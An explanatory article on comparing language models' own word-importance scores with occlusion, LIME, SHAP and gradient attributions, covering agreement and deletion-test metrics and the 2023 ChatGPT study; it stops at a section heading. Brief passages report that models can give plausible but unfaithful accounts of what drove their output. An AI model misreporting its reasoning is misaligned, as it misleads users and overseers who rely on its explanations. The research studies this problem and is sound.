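# Language models' own word-importance rankings compared with occlusion, LIME and other attribution scores

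## What is compared when a model names the words behind its decision?

A self-explanation is the answer a language model gives when asked which words of a text drove its decision about that text. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a one-line film review, "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education." They asked it to score the importance of every word and punctuation mark from −1 to 1, and then to give a label and a confidence. ChatGPT labelled the review positive with a confidence of 1.000. It gave "entertainment" and "education" 0.75 each, "Offers" and "rare" 0.5 each, and everything else 0.

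Earlier text classifiers, such as those built on the language model BERT, returned only a label, so researchers developed attribution methods to find out which words mattered. These methods score each input word by its effect on the output, without asking the model. They also work on a chatbot. A researcher can delete "entertainment" from the review, resubmit it and see how much the confidence changes. Repeating this for each of the other words produces a second set of scores for the same decision, which the researcher can compare with the chatbot's own scores. Huang and colleagues believed they were the first to study a chatbot's word scores rigorously in this way, and they found that ChatGPT's scores differed a good deal from those of the attribution methods.

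The comparison only makes sense if both sets of scores describe the same classifier. A chat model's output depends on its whole prompt, so changing the instructions effectively creates a new classifier. Huang and colleagues therefore sent every shortened review with the original prompt, including the request for word scores, and discarded the extra scores.

### Two forms of self-explanation

The answer about "entertainment and education" is a full-score explanation, with one number per word. The prompt defined the ends of the scale as negative and positive sentiment, so each number partly measures the word's importance and partly rates how favourable it sounds. An attribution score measures only the word's effect on the output. The model can give a strongly positive adjective a high rating even if removing the word would have left the label and confidence unchanged.

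The other form is the top-k list, which names only the k most important words. Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for roughly one word in five. For a review that begins "A film that takes you inside the rhythms of its subject", it listed "rhythms", "experience" and "watch". When they asked for full scores on the same review, it gave "rhythms" 0.7, "inside" and "experience" 0.6 each, and "watch" 0.4. So "inside" is among the three highest-scoring words but is missing from the top-k list.

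Lists are closer to what chatbots do unprompted. Huang and colleagues show an exchange in which ChatGPT, asked only whether a review of a *Lord of the Rings* film was positive, supported its answer with the phrases "gorgeously elaborate", "expanded vision" and "Middle-earth". In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) explicitly asked for phrases. In their example, Meta's Llama 3 8B labels a review negative and then names "Alas, these are only hints" as the phrase that influenced it most. To compare such an answer with word scores, the researchers gave every token (a word or piece of a word) inside the phrase a score of 1 and every other token a score of almost 0, then divided each score by the total. This simple conversion treats "Alas" and "are" as equally important, although the model named only the whole phrase.

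### Scores from deleting words

An attribution method needs a number to track, f(x), which is the model's output for the text x. With an open model, this is usually the probability of the label or its logarithm. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a software library from Meta that uses the log probability of the output text, summed over its tokens. Huang and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT's probabilities, so they used the confidence it wrote in its answer.

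Occlusion is the simplest method. It scores a word w by deleting it and subtracting the new output from the old:

a(w) = f(x) − f(x without w)

A positive score means that the output fell when the word was removed, and a negative score means that it rose. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) applied this idea to sentiment classifiers, using the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. The negative scores helped find errors. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which is praise, "bonehead" scored −0.82 for one network, which did better without the word. A review of n words takes n + 1 calls to the model, one for the full text and one for each deletion.

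ChatGPT gave the review "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" a confidence of 0.90. The confidence was still 0.90 without "ever", so the occlusion score of "ever" is 0. More than half of all the words in the study scored exactly 0. Huang and colleagues then kept deleting words from the same sentence without putting any back. The confidence fell to 0.80 when they deleted "greatest", stayed there when they deleted both hyphenated adjectives, and fell to 0.50 when they deleted "One". These later steps do not give occlusion scores, because occlusion restores each word before deleting the next, but they show that a word's effect depends on which other words remain.

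Suppose a classifier returns 0.9 for any review that contains "brilliant", "superb" or both, and 0.5 for a review with neither. If a review contains both, deleting either word alone leaves the output at 0.9, so occlusion gives each word a score of 0, even though deleting both would lower the output to 0.5.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, deals with this by deleting several words at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure. For a text, it runs as follows:

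1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random selection of its words missing. The number of words to keep is itself random.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Copies that keep most of the words count for more.
4. Choose at most K words, then fit a linear regression that predicts the output from the presence or absence of those words. The fit minimises the weighted sum of squared errors.

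Each word's coefficient is its score. In the invented case, a regression that weights all four possible copies equally gives "brilliant" and "superb" 0.2 each. LIME's weighting lowers both scores somewhat because it gives less weight to the copy that lacks both words, the only copy in which the output changes.

The scores depend on which copies LIME happens to draw. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME's results. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that if the model behaves in a strongly non-linear way even near the original text, no linear regression may describe it faithfully. LIME also takes far more computation than occlusion. Its standard software makes 5,000 copies by default. Huang and colleagues cut this to ten per token, an average of 183 calls to ChatGPT for each explanation, and each explanation still took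 about 20 minutes.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes its formula from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payout among players who earned it jointly. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the words as the players and the output as the payout. Imagine building the review from nothing, one word at a time, and noting how much the output changes when w arrives. The Shapley value of w is the average of that change over all possible orders:

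φ(w) = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {w}) − f(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of words that leaves out w, |S| is the number of words in S, and f(S) is the output when only those words are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before w. In the invented case there are two orders. Whichever of "brilliant" and "superb" comes first raises the output by 0.4 and the other adds nothing, so each word averages 0.2.

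These scores and the output for the empty text add up to the model's output for the full text, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. Here 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9. The equal-weight regression above also gave scores of 0.2 and 0.2, but its intercept was 0.6, so it predicts 1.0 for a text on which the model returns 0.9. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of word effects, only the Shapley values satisfy local accuracy and two other conditions. An absent word must get no credit, and a word's score must not fall when the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before in every context.

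Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of the words. The reviews in the ChatGPT study averaged about 18 words, and an 18-word review has 262,144 subsets. In practice researchers estimate the values, either by averaging over a sample of random orders or with Kernel SHAP, which replaces LIME's weights with ones that make the regression produce the Shapley values. Those weights favour copies that are nearly complete or nearly empty. For a ten-word text, a copy with one word left counts 70 times as much as a copy with five.

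All three methods need a way to represent a missing word. Huang and colleagues deleted the word, which can leave text unlike anything in the model's training data. Miglani and colleagues give the example of a man who lives in Palm Coast, Florida. Changing only "Palm" produces a city that does not exist, and the output may change for that reason. They recommend replacing the whole name with another city's. That reads more naturally, but it measures the effect of naming Palm Coast instead of, say, Seattle, which is slightly different from the effect of naming a city at all.

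### Scores from inside the network

The remaining methods leave the text intact and use the network's internal arithmetic. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, before it does anything else. The gradient records how fast the output would change if those numbers moved slightly. Gradient × input multiplies each number in the embedding by its gradient and adds up the products to give the token one score:

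score(i) = Σ over d of eᵢ(d) × ∂f/∂eᵢ(d)

where eᵢ(d) is the d-th number in the embedding of token i. It takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass, however long the text.

Gradient × input is limited because a gradient only describes how the output changes close to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient × input gives x no credit, although x is the only reason the output is 1. Randl and colleagues argue that the ambiguity of natural language partly protects large language models from such flat regions, and they checked the size of the gradients in each of their experiments.

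Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as the remedy. The method starts from a baseline b that stands for the absence of information, for text usually an embedding of all zeros. It moves in a straight line from b to the real input x and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

In the flat example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(b), so users can check the calculation. A computer replaces the integral with a sum over small steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

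Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the output score as a fixed amount of "relevance" and distributes it backward through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input words. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed into it, typically in proportion to what each contributed. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the governing principle as conservation, meaning that the relevance in every layer adds up to the output score.

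Researchers using LRP must choose a rule for each type of operation, and the choice affects the result. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, with a rule that splits relevance equally between two factors. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 receives 12 and the other two inputs receive 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 receives 12 instead, even though the function and the output are the same. Occlusion gives every factor 24 in both cases, because setting any one of them to 0 makes the product 0.

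The table shows what each procedure requires for a review of 18 words, counting each word as one token.

| Procedure | Access to the model | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | Text output | No extra call if it comes with the label, otherwise one |
| Occlusion | A probability or stated confidence | 19 calls |
| LIME | A probability or stated confidence | 180 calls at ten per word, 5,000 at the software default |
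| SHAP, exact | A probability or stated confidence | 262,144 calls |
| SHAP, sampled | A probability or stated confidence | About 18 calls per random order |
| Gradient × input | Weights | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Weights | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Weights, and a rule for each layer type | One forward and one backward pass |

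The access each method needs, shown in the access column, largely determines which comparisons researchers can make. When a company offers a model only through an interface, outsiders can't use the last three methods because they don't have the weights. Studies that compare self-explanations with gradients therefore use open models such as Llama and Gemma.

### Agreement, faithfulness and plausibility

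Two sets of scores can be assessed for agreement, faithfulness and plausibility. Agreement is how similar the two sets are. Faithfulness is how well either set reflects what determined the model's output. Plausibility is how well a set matches the words people would pick, and researchers often measure it against human rationales, the words that annotators marked as evidence for a label.

ChatGPT's scores for the first review are highly plausible, since most readers would also pick "entertainment" and "education". But plausibility is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model trained on many reviews could predict which words a person would underline, whatever led it to the label. Agreement between explanations is weak evidence too. Two explanations can match because both give high scores to emotional adjectives while the model relied on something else, and a faithful explanation will disagree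 with an unfaithful one.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing faithfulness with plausibility is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst outcome there. They also reject human ratings as a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it.

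Checking whether explanations improve people's decisions also doesn't establish whether they reflect how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model worked.

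The usual alternative is a deletion test, which removes the words an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes. The test doesn't rely on human opinion, but it assumes that words contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg list this among the field's working assumptions without endorsing it. The assumption fails when a text contains both "brilliant" and "superb" and either word is enough to produce the same output. Removing only "brilliant" would then change nothing, so an explanation that correctly ranked it first would fail the test.

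Occlusion is an incomplete standard for grading self-explanations. You et al. come close to treating it as the truth, using it as the reference for judging methods that need less computation. They use it because it depends only on what the model does with its inputs, not on how the network is built. An occlusion score is a correct measure of what happens when one word is removed, but which words drove the decision is a broader question. If two words together settled the label but removing either one alone changes nothing, occlusion scores both zero, which is a poor answer to that question.

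The other methods are just as hard to validate. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first input, while the Shapley calculation splits it evenly. Each result is correct by its method's definition, and the researchers concede that preferring one over the other is somewhat subjective. They also could not think of an empirical test that would show whether a strange score came from unnatural input, a faulty model or a faulty attribution method. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe the decision process directly and the available proxies rest on different assumptions.

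Disagreeing with LIME or occlusion does not make a self-explanation wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg reason that any explanation simpler than the model must lose information, so they suggest asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input instead of searching for a perfectly faithful explanation. Researchers can get nearer to a known answer by altering the training data so that a model must rely on a particular cue to be accurate, then checking whether an explanation identifies that cue. Huang and colleagues left this approach to future work because they could reach ChatGPT only through its interface and retraining it would have been expensive.

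## How are two word rankings compared, and how is a ranking tested against the model?

Language models' own importance scores are in different units from occlusion and LIME scores. For example, ChatGPT gave "entertainment" a score of 0.75 in "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education.", which does not correspond to a fixed occlusion or LIME score. Most studies therefore compare the top-ranked words or the order of all the words.

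For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-one said two explanations disagree when their top features differ, 19 when features have opposite signs, and 18 when the top features are in a different order. Sixteen looked at the order of particular pairs, such as whether salary outranks credit score in a loan decision. Twenty-four thought the raw values from different methods were not comparable. The researchers turned these answers into six measures, which Huang and colleagues later applied to ChatGPT.

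### Agreement on the top words

Feature agreement is the share of words that two explanations, A and B, have in common among their k highest-ranked:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

The table compares ChatGPT's published scores with invented occlusion scores. The invented scores assume that deleting "rare" lowers ChatGPT's confidence from 1.0 to 0.7, deleting "entertainment" lowers it to 0.8, deleting "Offers" lowers it to 0.9, and deleting any other word has no effect. Words with equal scores each get the average of the ranks they occupy.

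| Word | ChatGPT's score | Rank | Occlusion score (invented) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 3 |
| that | 0 | 7 | 0 | 6.5 |
| rare | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| combination | 0 | 7 | 0 | 6.5 |
| of | 0 | 7 | 0 | 6.5 |
| entertainment | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2 |
| and | 0 | 7 | 0 | 6.5 |
| education | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| . | 0 | 7 | 0 | 6.5 |

ChatGPT's top two words are "entertainment" and "education", and occlusion's are "rare" and "entertainment". The two lists share one of their two words, so feature agreement at k = 2 is 0.5.

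A random ranking would also score above zero on average. Each of ChatGPT's top two words has a 2/9 chance of landing in the top two of a random ranking of nine tokens, so the expected agreement is 2/9, or 0.22. The chance of at least one shared word is 15/36, about 42%. An agreement of 0.5 on one sentence is therefore weak evidence, so researchers average over many texts.

Two random rankings of a text's n words share k/n of their top k words on average, so agreement figures from studies that use different k or n are hard to compare. Krishna and colleagues compared the top 5 of 7 features for a dataset on criminal reoffending. Random rankings agree on 71% of the top five on average, and agreement can't fall below 60% because any two sets of five out of seven share at least three members. For news sentences they compared the top 11 words, a quarter of the average length, so chance agreement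 is about 25%.

Rank agreement is stricter, since a word counts only if it holds the same position in both top-k lists. This lowers the agreement expected by chance to 1/n. In the example, "entertainment" is second in the occlusion ranking, but ChatGPT gave it the same score as "education". If a coin toss breaks the tie by putting "education" first, "entertainment" is second in both rankings and rank agreement is 0.5. Otherwise, it is 0.

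Ties can also change feature agreement. Suppose deleting "entertainment" had lowered the confidence by only 0.1, the same as "Offers". The two words would then tie for second place in the occlusion ranking, and breaking the tie at random would give a feature agreement of 0.5 or 0. The average, 0.25, is barely above chance.

Sign agreement counts the words that are in both top-k sets and have the same sign in both. Signed rank agreement requires the same sign and the same position. Krishna and colleagues choose the top k by magnitude, ignoring sign, which makes a big difference for some of ChatGPT's answers. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a negative review of a film whose star spends the whole film in a coma, ChatGPT gave "good" 0.8, "coma" −0.7 and "sign" 0.6. "Coma" ranks second by magnitude but last of 21 tokens when they are ordered from most positive to most negative.

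The sign of a score can mean different things in different methods. ChatGPT's minus sign on "coma" means negative sentiment. Occlusion would give the word a positive score if it measured the model's confidence in the label "negative" and deleting "coma" lowered that confidence. The signs would then disagree, even though the word is a reason for the label in both explanations. Researchers avoid this by measuring the probability of a positive label for every review.

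### Agreement over the whole text

Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves. For scores aᵢ and bᵢ with means ā and b̄, it is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[ Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)² ]

Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and averages 0 for unrelated scores. It is unaffected by differences in scale but depends on the spacing between scores, so one very large score can dominate it. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks. In the example, Pearson gives 0.60 and Spearman gives 0.64.

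The two explanations have a Spearman correlation of 0.64, but about half of its numerator comes from the five tokens that both scored at 0, including "of", "and" and the full stop. They agree little on the words that matter. ChatGPT put "education" in joint first place, for example, while occlusion gave it 0. Krishna and colleagues define their rank correlation over a chosen set of features, and the choice can reverse the result. The Spearman correlation is −0.45 over only the four words to which ChatGPT gave a nonzero score.

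Researchers can't avoid ties in scores like these, so they need a rule for them. One option is to give each word the average rank, as in the table. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, do this, but they print a shortcut formula:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / [m(m² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between a word's two ranks and m is the number of words. The shortcut equals the full formula only when no words tie. On the example it gives 0.73 instead of 0.64. Their attribution scores came from LIME and integrated gradients, which rarely produce exact ties, so the error should matter less there than it would for ChatGPT's rounded scores.

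Another option is to break ties at random. In the example, this means randomly ordering the words within each tied group: the two at 0.75, the two at 0.5 and the five at 0 in one ranking, and the six with an occlusion score of 0 in the other. Depending on the draw, the Spearman correlation lies anywhere between 0.02 and 0.92, with an average of 0.49, even though the model and both explanations are unchanged. Over a large sample the random variation averages out, but the average stays below the 0.64 from shared ranks, so studies with different tie rules will report different agreement for identical scores.

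Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of word pairs that both explanations put in the same order. Unrelated rankings without ties agree on half the pairs on average. In the example, 19 of the 36 pairs are tied in neither explanation, and the explanations agree on 16 of those. Krishna and colleagues' formula assigns a pair 1 if the first word is more important and 0 otherwise, so a tie is scored as if the second word were more important. Taken literally, this makes the result depend on the order the words are listed in. Agreement is 31/36, or 0.86, when they are listed from left to right and 28/36, or 0.78, from right to left.

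Some studies use cosine similarity, which compares the two sets of scores without first subtracting their means. Admoni and colleagues tried both cosine and Spearman when comparing the input words behind a model's answer with those behind its written explanation. They had Llama 3.1 8B generate five explanations for each of a set of commonsense questions and scored the words with LIME. Average cosine similarity was 0.077 for the worst of the five explanations and 0.087 for the best. The Spearman figures were 0.05 and 0.32, and they preferred Spearman for this wider gap. The wider gap is an advantage only if it reflects real differences between the explanations, since a noisy measure would also produce a gap between the best and worst of five.

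### Lists without an order

A top-k list may give no order among its words, and human annotators usually just mark words. For such sets the common measures are F1 and Cohen's kappa. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, use F1, which combines precision, the share of the model's words that the annotators also marked, with recall, the share of the annotators' words that the model found:

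F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When the two lists are equally long, precision and recall are the same and F1 equals feature agreement, so F1 has the same chance level problem. Fayyaz and colleagues measured F1 for randomly chosen words and got 0.27 on e-SNLI (a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another), 0.34 on FEVER (a fact-checking dataset), and 0.22 on short biographies of medical professionals. An F1 of 0.30 would therefore be above chance on e-SNLI and the biographies but below chance on FEVER.

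Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of words that the two lists either both include or both leave out, and pₑ is the share expected if each list kept its length but its words were chosen at random. In the example, ignoring order, both top-two lists include "entertainment" and both leave out the same six words, so pₒ is 7/9, or 0.78. pₑ is 0.65, which gives a kappa of 0.36. For lists of equal length, kappa is feature agreement rescaled so that chance agreement is 0 and a perfect match is 1.

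Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, compute kappa for each text and then average the values. They chose kappa over F1 because F1 doesn't correct for chance agreement and tends to be higher when people mark closer to half of the text. Kappa is usually lower than F1 for the same lists, so a kappa of 0.4 can't be compared directly with an F1 of 0.4.

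### Testing a ranking by deleting words

None of the agreement measures involves the model, so researchers also use deletion tests. The two most common are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of datasets with human rationales, made standard. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output falls when the top words go. Sufficiency measures how far the output falls short when only the top words remain. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, average over every possible cut-off for a text x of L words:

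comprehensiveness = 1/(L + 1) × Σ from l = 0 to L of [ f(x) − f(x without its top l words) ]

sufficiency = 1/(L + 1) × Σ from l = 0 to L of [ f(x) − f(only the top l words of x) ]

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good, but the names and directions of these scores vary. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reverses sufficiency so that higher is better. Its main finding is that human rationales do not necessarily do well on either test. An explanation can therefore match the words people marked more closely without scoring better on the deletion tests.

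The cut-offs also vary. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) averages over cut-offs at the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens, rather than continuing until no text is left. Huang and colleagues evaluated ChatGPT's top-k lists at a single cut-off, removing or keeping all k words at once, because the lists gave no usable order.

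One example starts with the review "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever", which has ten tokens counting punctuation, and deletes them one after another. ChatGPT's confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.80 at the second deletion and to 0.50 at the fifth, where it stayed. If an empty text also gets 0.50, the comprehensiveness of that deletion order is 0.25.

Two further tests use only the label. The first removes the top-ranked word and records whether the label changes. The second removes words in ranked order until the label changes and records the fraction removed, or 1 if the label never changes. A lower fraction is better. Huang and colleagues count a confidence above 0.5 as positive, so the label in the example changes at the fifth of ten deletions and the fraction is 0.5.

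The deletion rank correlation is the Spearman correlation between an explanation's word scores and the drop in the model's output when each word alone is deleted from the full text. Chan and colleagues use the Pearson correlation instead.

Fayyaz and colleagues mask all the words in an explanation at once and report the flip rate, the percentage of texts whose label changes. For comparison, they report that after they fine-tuned Mistral 7B on e-SNLI, masking randomly chosen words flipped 27% of labels, masking the words that people had marked flipped 50%, and masking every word flipped 69%. An explanation with a flip rate of 30% for that model would be little better than random words. These comparisons matter because some models barely react to masking, which is one of several objections to using these tests on language models.

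### Why single-word tests favour occlusion

Deletion rank correlation compares an explanation with the effect of deleting each word on its own. Those effects are the occlusion scores, so occlusion gets a 1. ChatGPT's explanation gets 0.64 in the example, which is the same as its Spearman correlation with occlusion, so reporting both adds no information.

The top-word test has a similar bias. Occlusion's top word is the one whose deletion lowers the model's output most. In a two-label classifier, if there is a word whose deletion changes the label, deleting occlusion's top word also changes it, so no other ranking can do better. With three or more labels, deleting a word that causes a smaller drop can sometimes change the label instead, if one rival label gains the whole drop. Zhou and Shah state both results as a theorem and ask why anyone who trusted these tests would use another method.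 If a self-explanation does worse than occlusion on these tests, that shows only that the two rankings differ.

Ties reduce this advantage. If researchers break ties at random, separately for the explanation and the deletion effects, even two identical sets of scores can produce different rankings. When the invented occlusion scores are compared with themselves in this way, the correlation averages 0.71 instead of 1, and it approaches 0 as more words tie. Huang and colleagues say this is why occlusion did not reach 1 on ChatGPT.

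Zhou and Shah point out that the top-word test fails on redundant words, which occlusion also handles badly. Tests that remove several words can still separate good rankings from bad ones. For the text "brilliant and superb film", the invented classifier's output drops from 0.9 to 0.5 only when both adjectives are missing. A ranking that starts with the two adjectives has a comprehensiveness of 0.24, and one that ends with them has 0.08. Occlusion gives all four words the same score, so its comprehensiveness is averaged over random orders, which gives 0.13.

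Zhou and Shah found a similar gap on a real model, a version of RoBERTa (a successor to BERT) fine-tuned on film reviews. Occlusion had a comprehensiveness of 0.51, compared with 0.22 for random rankings, 0.61 for SHAP and 0.68 for LIME. SHAP and LIME both measure the effect of removing several words together. Zhou and Shah then searched directly for the word order with the highest comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, and the order they found had a comprehensiveness of 0.74. So comprehensiveness also favors methods that resemble it, though no standard method is guaranteed the best score.

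### How far the tests can be trusted

Different tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Chan and colleagues compared four attribution methods on a small convolutional network's prediction for one review, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME was best and occlusion worst when measured by the fraction of words removed before the prediction flipped, but the two swapped places when measured by sufficiency.

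To find out which tests are more informative, they built 8,000 pairs of explanations for each model and dataset. Each pair had one explanation from a real attribution method and one with random scores. A useful test should give the real one the better result. For BERT, this happened in 77% of pairs with comprehensiveness, 74% with sufficiency, and about 67% with each of two other tests, the fraction of words removed before the label flips and the single-deletion correlation. It happened in only 8% of pairs with the top-word test, mostly because removing one word seldom changes the label, so both explanations get the same score.

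This procedure assumes that LIME, occlusion and gradients are more faithful than random numbers, which is a weak assumption. The procedure doesn't show that a test can distinguish a good explanation from a mediocre one, which a comparison between self-explanations and attribution methods requires. Even comprehensiveness gave the random scores an equal or better result in almost a quarter of the pairs.

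A test that removes words one by one needs an order, which an unordered list does not provide. Brandl and Eberle mask words step by step and track the difference in probability between the correct answer and the alternative. For words selected by a model or a person, they tried a random order and a "greedy" one, which at each step masks the remaining words that lower that difference most. The greedy order is based on the test's own measurements, whereas attribution methods were tested with their own rankings. A steeper fall for a greedily ordered self-explanation may therefore reflect the ordering as well as the model's choice of words.

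## What did the 2023 study of ChatGPT find?

In October 2023 Huang and colleagues reported that ChatGPT's word scores did about as well as occlusion and LIME on deletion tests, although the three methods disagreed strongly about which words mattered. ChatGPT gave its word scores and confidences as round numbers that often stayed the same when a word was removed, which makes both the disagreement and the similar test results hard to interpret.

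### The experiment

The researchers drew 100 sentences at random from the test set of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews labeled from 0 (totally negative) to 1 (totally positive). They counted labels above 0.5 as positive. The sample was small because the full set of experiments took about half an hour per sentence, and OpenAI charged for calls to the model and limited how often the researchers could make them. They set the temperature to 0, so ChatGPT always wrote its most likely next token.

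The study used two main prompts. In the explain-then-predict prompt, ChatGPT scored every word and then gave a label and a confidence. In the predict-then-explain prompt, it gave the label and confidence first. Because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, the label can depend on the word scores only when the scores come first. Accuracy was 85% with the scores first and 88% with the label first, compared with 92% when ChatGPT gave no scores.

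Both prompts told ChatGPT to do its best whether or not the sentence made sense. Without that instruction, it sometimes refused to classify a review with missing words, and the deletion tests require a classification for every fragment. The researchers also struggled to get scores in a consistent format until they asked for a Python list. They worried that this unnatural format might make the scores less faithful, so they also tried more natural prompts that asked for the k most important words, but these did no better overall.

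Huang and colleagues treated each prompt as a separate classifier and calculated occlusion and LIME scores for each. Under the explain-then-predict prompt, ChatGPT therefore wrote a new set of word scores for every shortened review before stating its confidence. When the researchers deleted "entertainment", the confidence could change because the word was gone or because ChatGPT had scored the remaining words differently. Both effects are part of how that classifier works, so the occlusion scores are valid for it, but they may not be valid for ChatGPT when a user asks only for a label.

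### The deletion tests

The table gives the average results. Higher is better for comprehensiveness, top-word flips and deletion rank correlation, and lower is better for the other two tests.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Label flips when top word goes | Fraction removed before label flips | Deletion rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Explain-then-predict** | | | | | |
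| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 18% | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 13% | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| Self-explanation | 0.19 | 0.25 | 16% | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| **Predict-then-explain** | | | | | |
| Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Self-explanation | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% | 0.56 | −0.01 |

The two halves of the table describe different classifiers, so the self-explanation's higher comprehensiveness when the label came first (0.27, compared with 0.19) does not mean that ChatGPT explained itself better.

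Within each half, no explanation was best on every test. Removing the top-ranked word flipped the most labels when occlusion did the ranking, which is likely given how occlusion is defined. ChatGPT's own scores did slightly better than occlusion on all the tests that remove several words, and LIME had the best sufficiency under both prompts. Most of the gaps are small for a sample of 100 reviews. A flip rate of 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and the table has no error bars.

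LIME took about 20 minutes for each review, while ChatGPT produced its own scores in the same call as the label. Huang and colleagues concluded that self-explanations could replace LIME and require less computation. In a later summary for a general audience, they described self-explanations as "just as good as these older methods". Sarkar (2024), who argues that language models cannot explain themselves, mentions a single study reporting word scores comparable to LIME's, and contrasts it with a larger body of work in which models misreported the reasons for their output.

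The study used a weakened form of LIME, with only ten altered copies of the review per token. For an 18-word review, LIME's regression had to estimate up to 18 word scores from about 180 outputs, many of which were the same round number. ChatGPT's own scores might compare less favorably with a LIME explanation that used more copies.

The study also has no random baseline, which is a more serious gap. When Zhou and Shah tested RoBERTa on the same collection of reviews, random word orders scored 0.22 on comprehensiveness and 0.21 on sufficiency. On ChatGPT, all three explanations scored between 0.15 and 0.27 on comprehensiveness and between 0.20 and 0.26 on sufficiency, close to the random result on RoBERTa.

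The two models' figures are not directly comparable, because ChatGPT's stated confidence behaves differently from RoBERTa's probability. For the review that begins "One of the greatest family-oriented", the confidence started at 0.90 and never fell below 0.50, even when only a comma was left. If an empty text also gets 0.50, a deletion order that lowered the confidence to 0.50 at the first step would have a comprehensiveness of only 0.36. A result of 0.27 could therefore be quite good for ChatGPT. To check this, researchers would have to delete words from the same reviews in random order and compare the results.

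Comparing explanations with a random baseline can change the results considerably for newer models. *ICE* (2026) used two tests to judge explanations from ten frontier models on six reasoning tasks. The first counted an explanation as good if its comprehensiveness was above 0.5, and the second if it beat random tokens often enough. The two tests disagreed on comprehensiveness in 44% of 120 cases. In 92% of those disagreements, the explanation passed the first test but failed the second, because removing almost any text made the output worse. The explanations were steps of written reasoning, not word scores, but the same problem could affect any test that deletes text.

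### Disagreement between every pair

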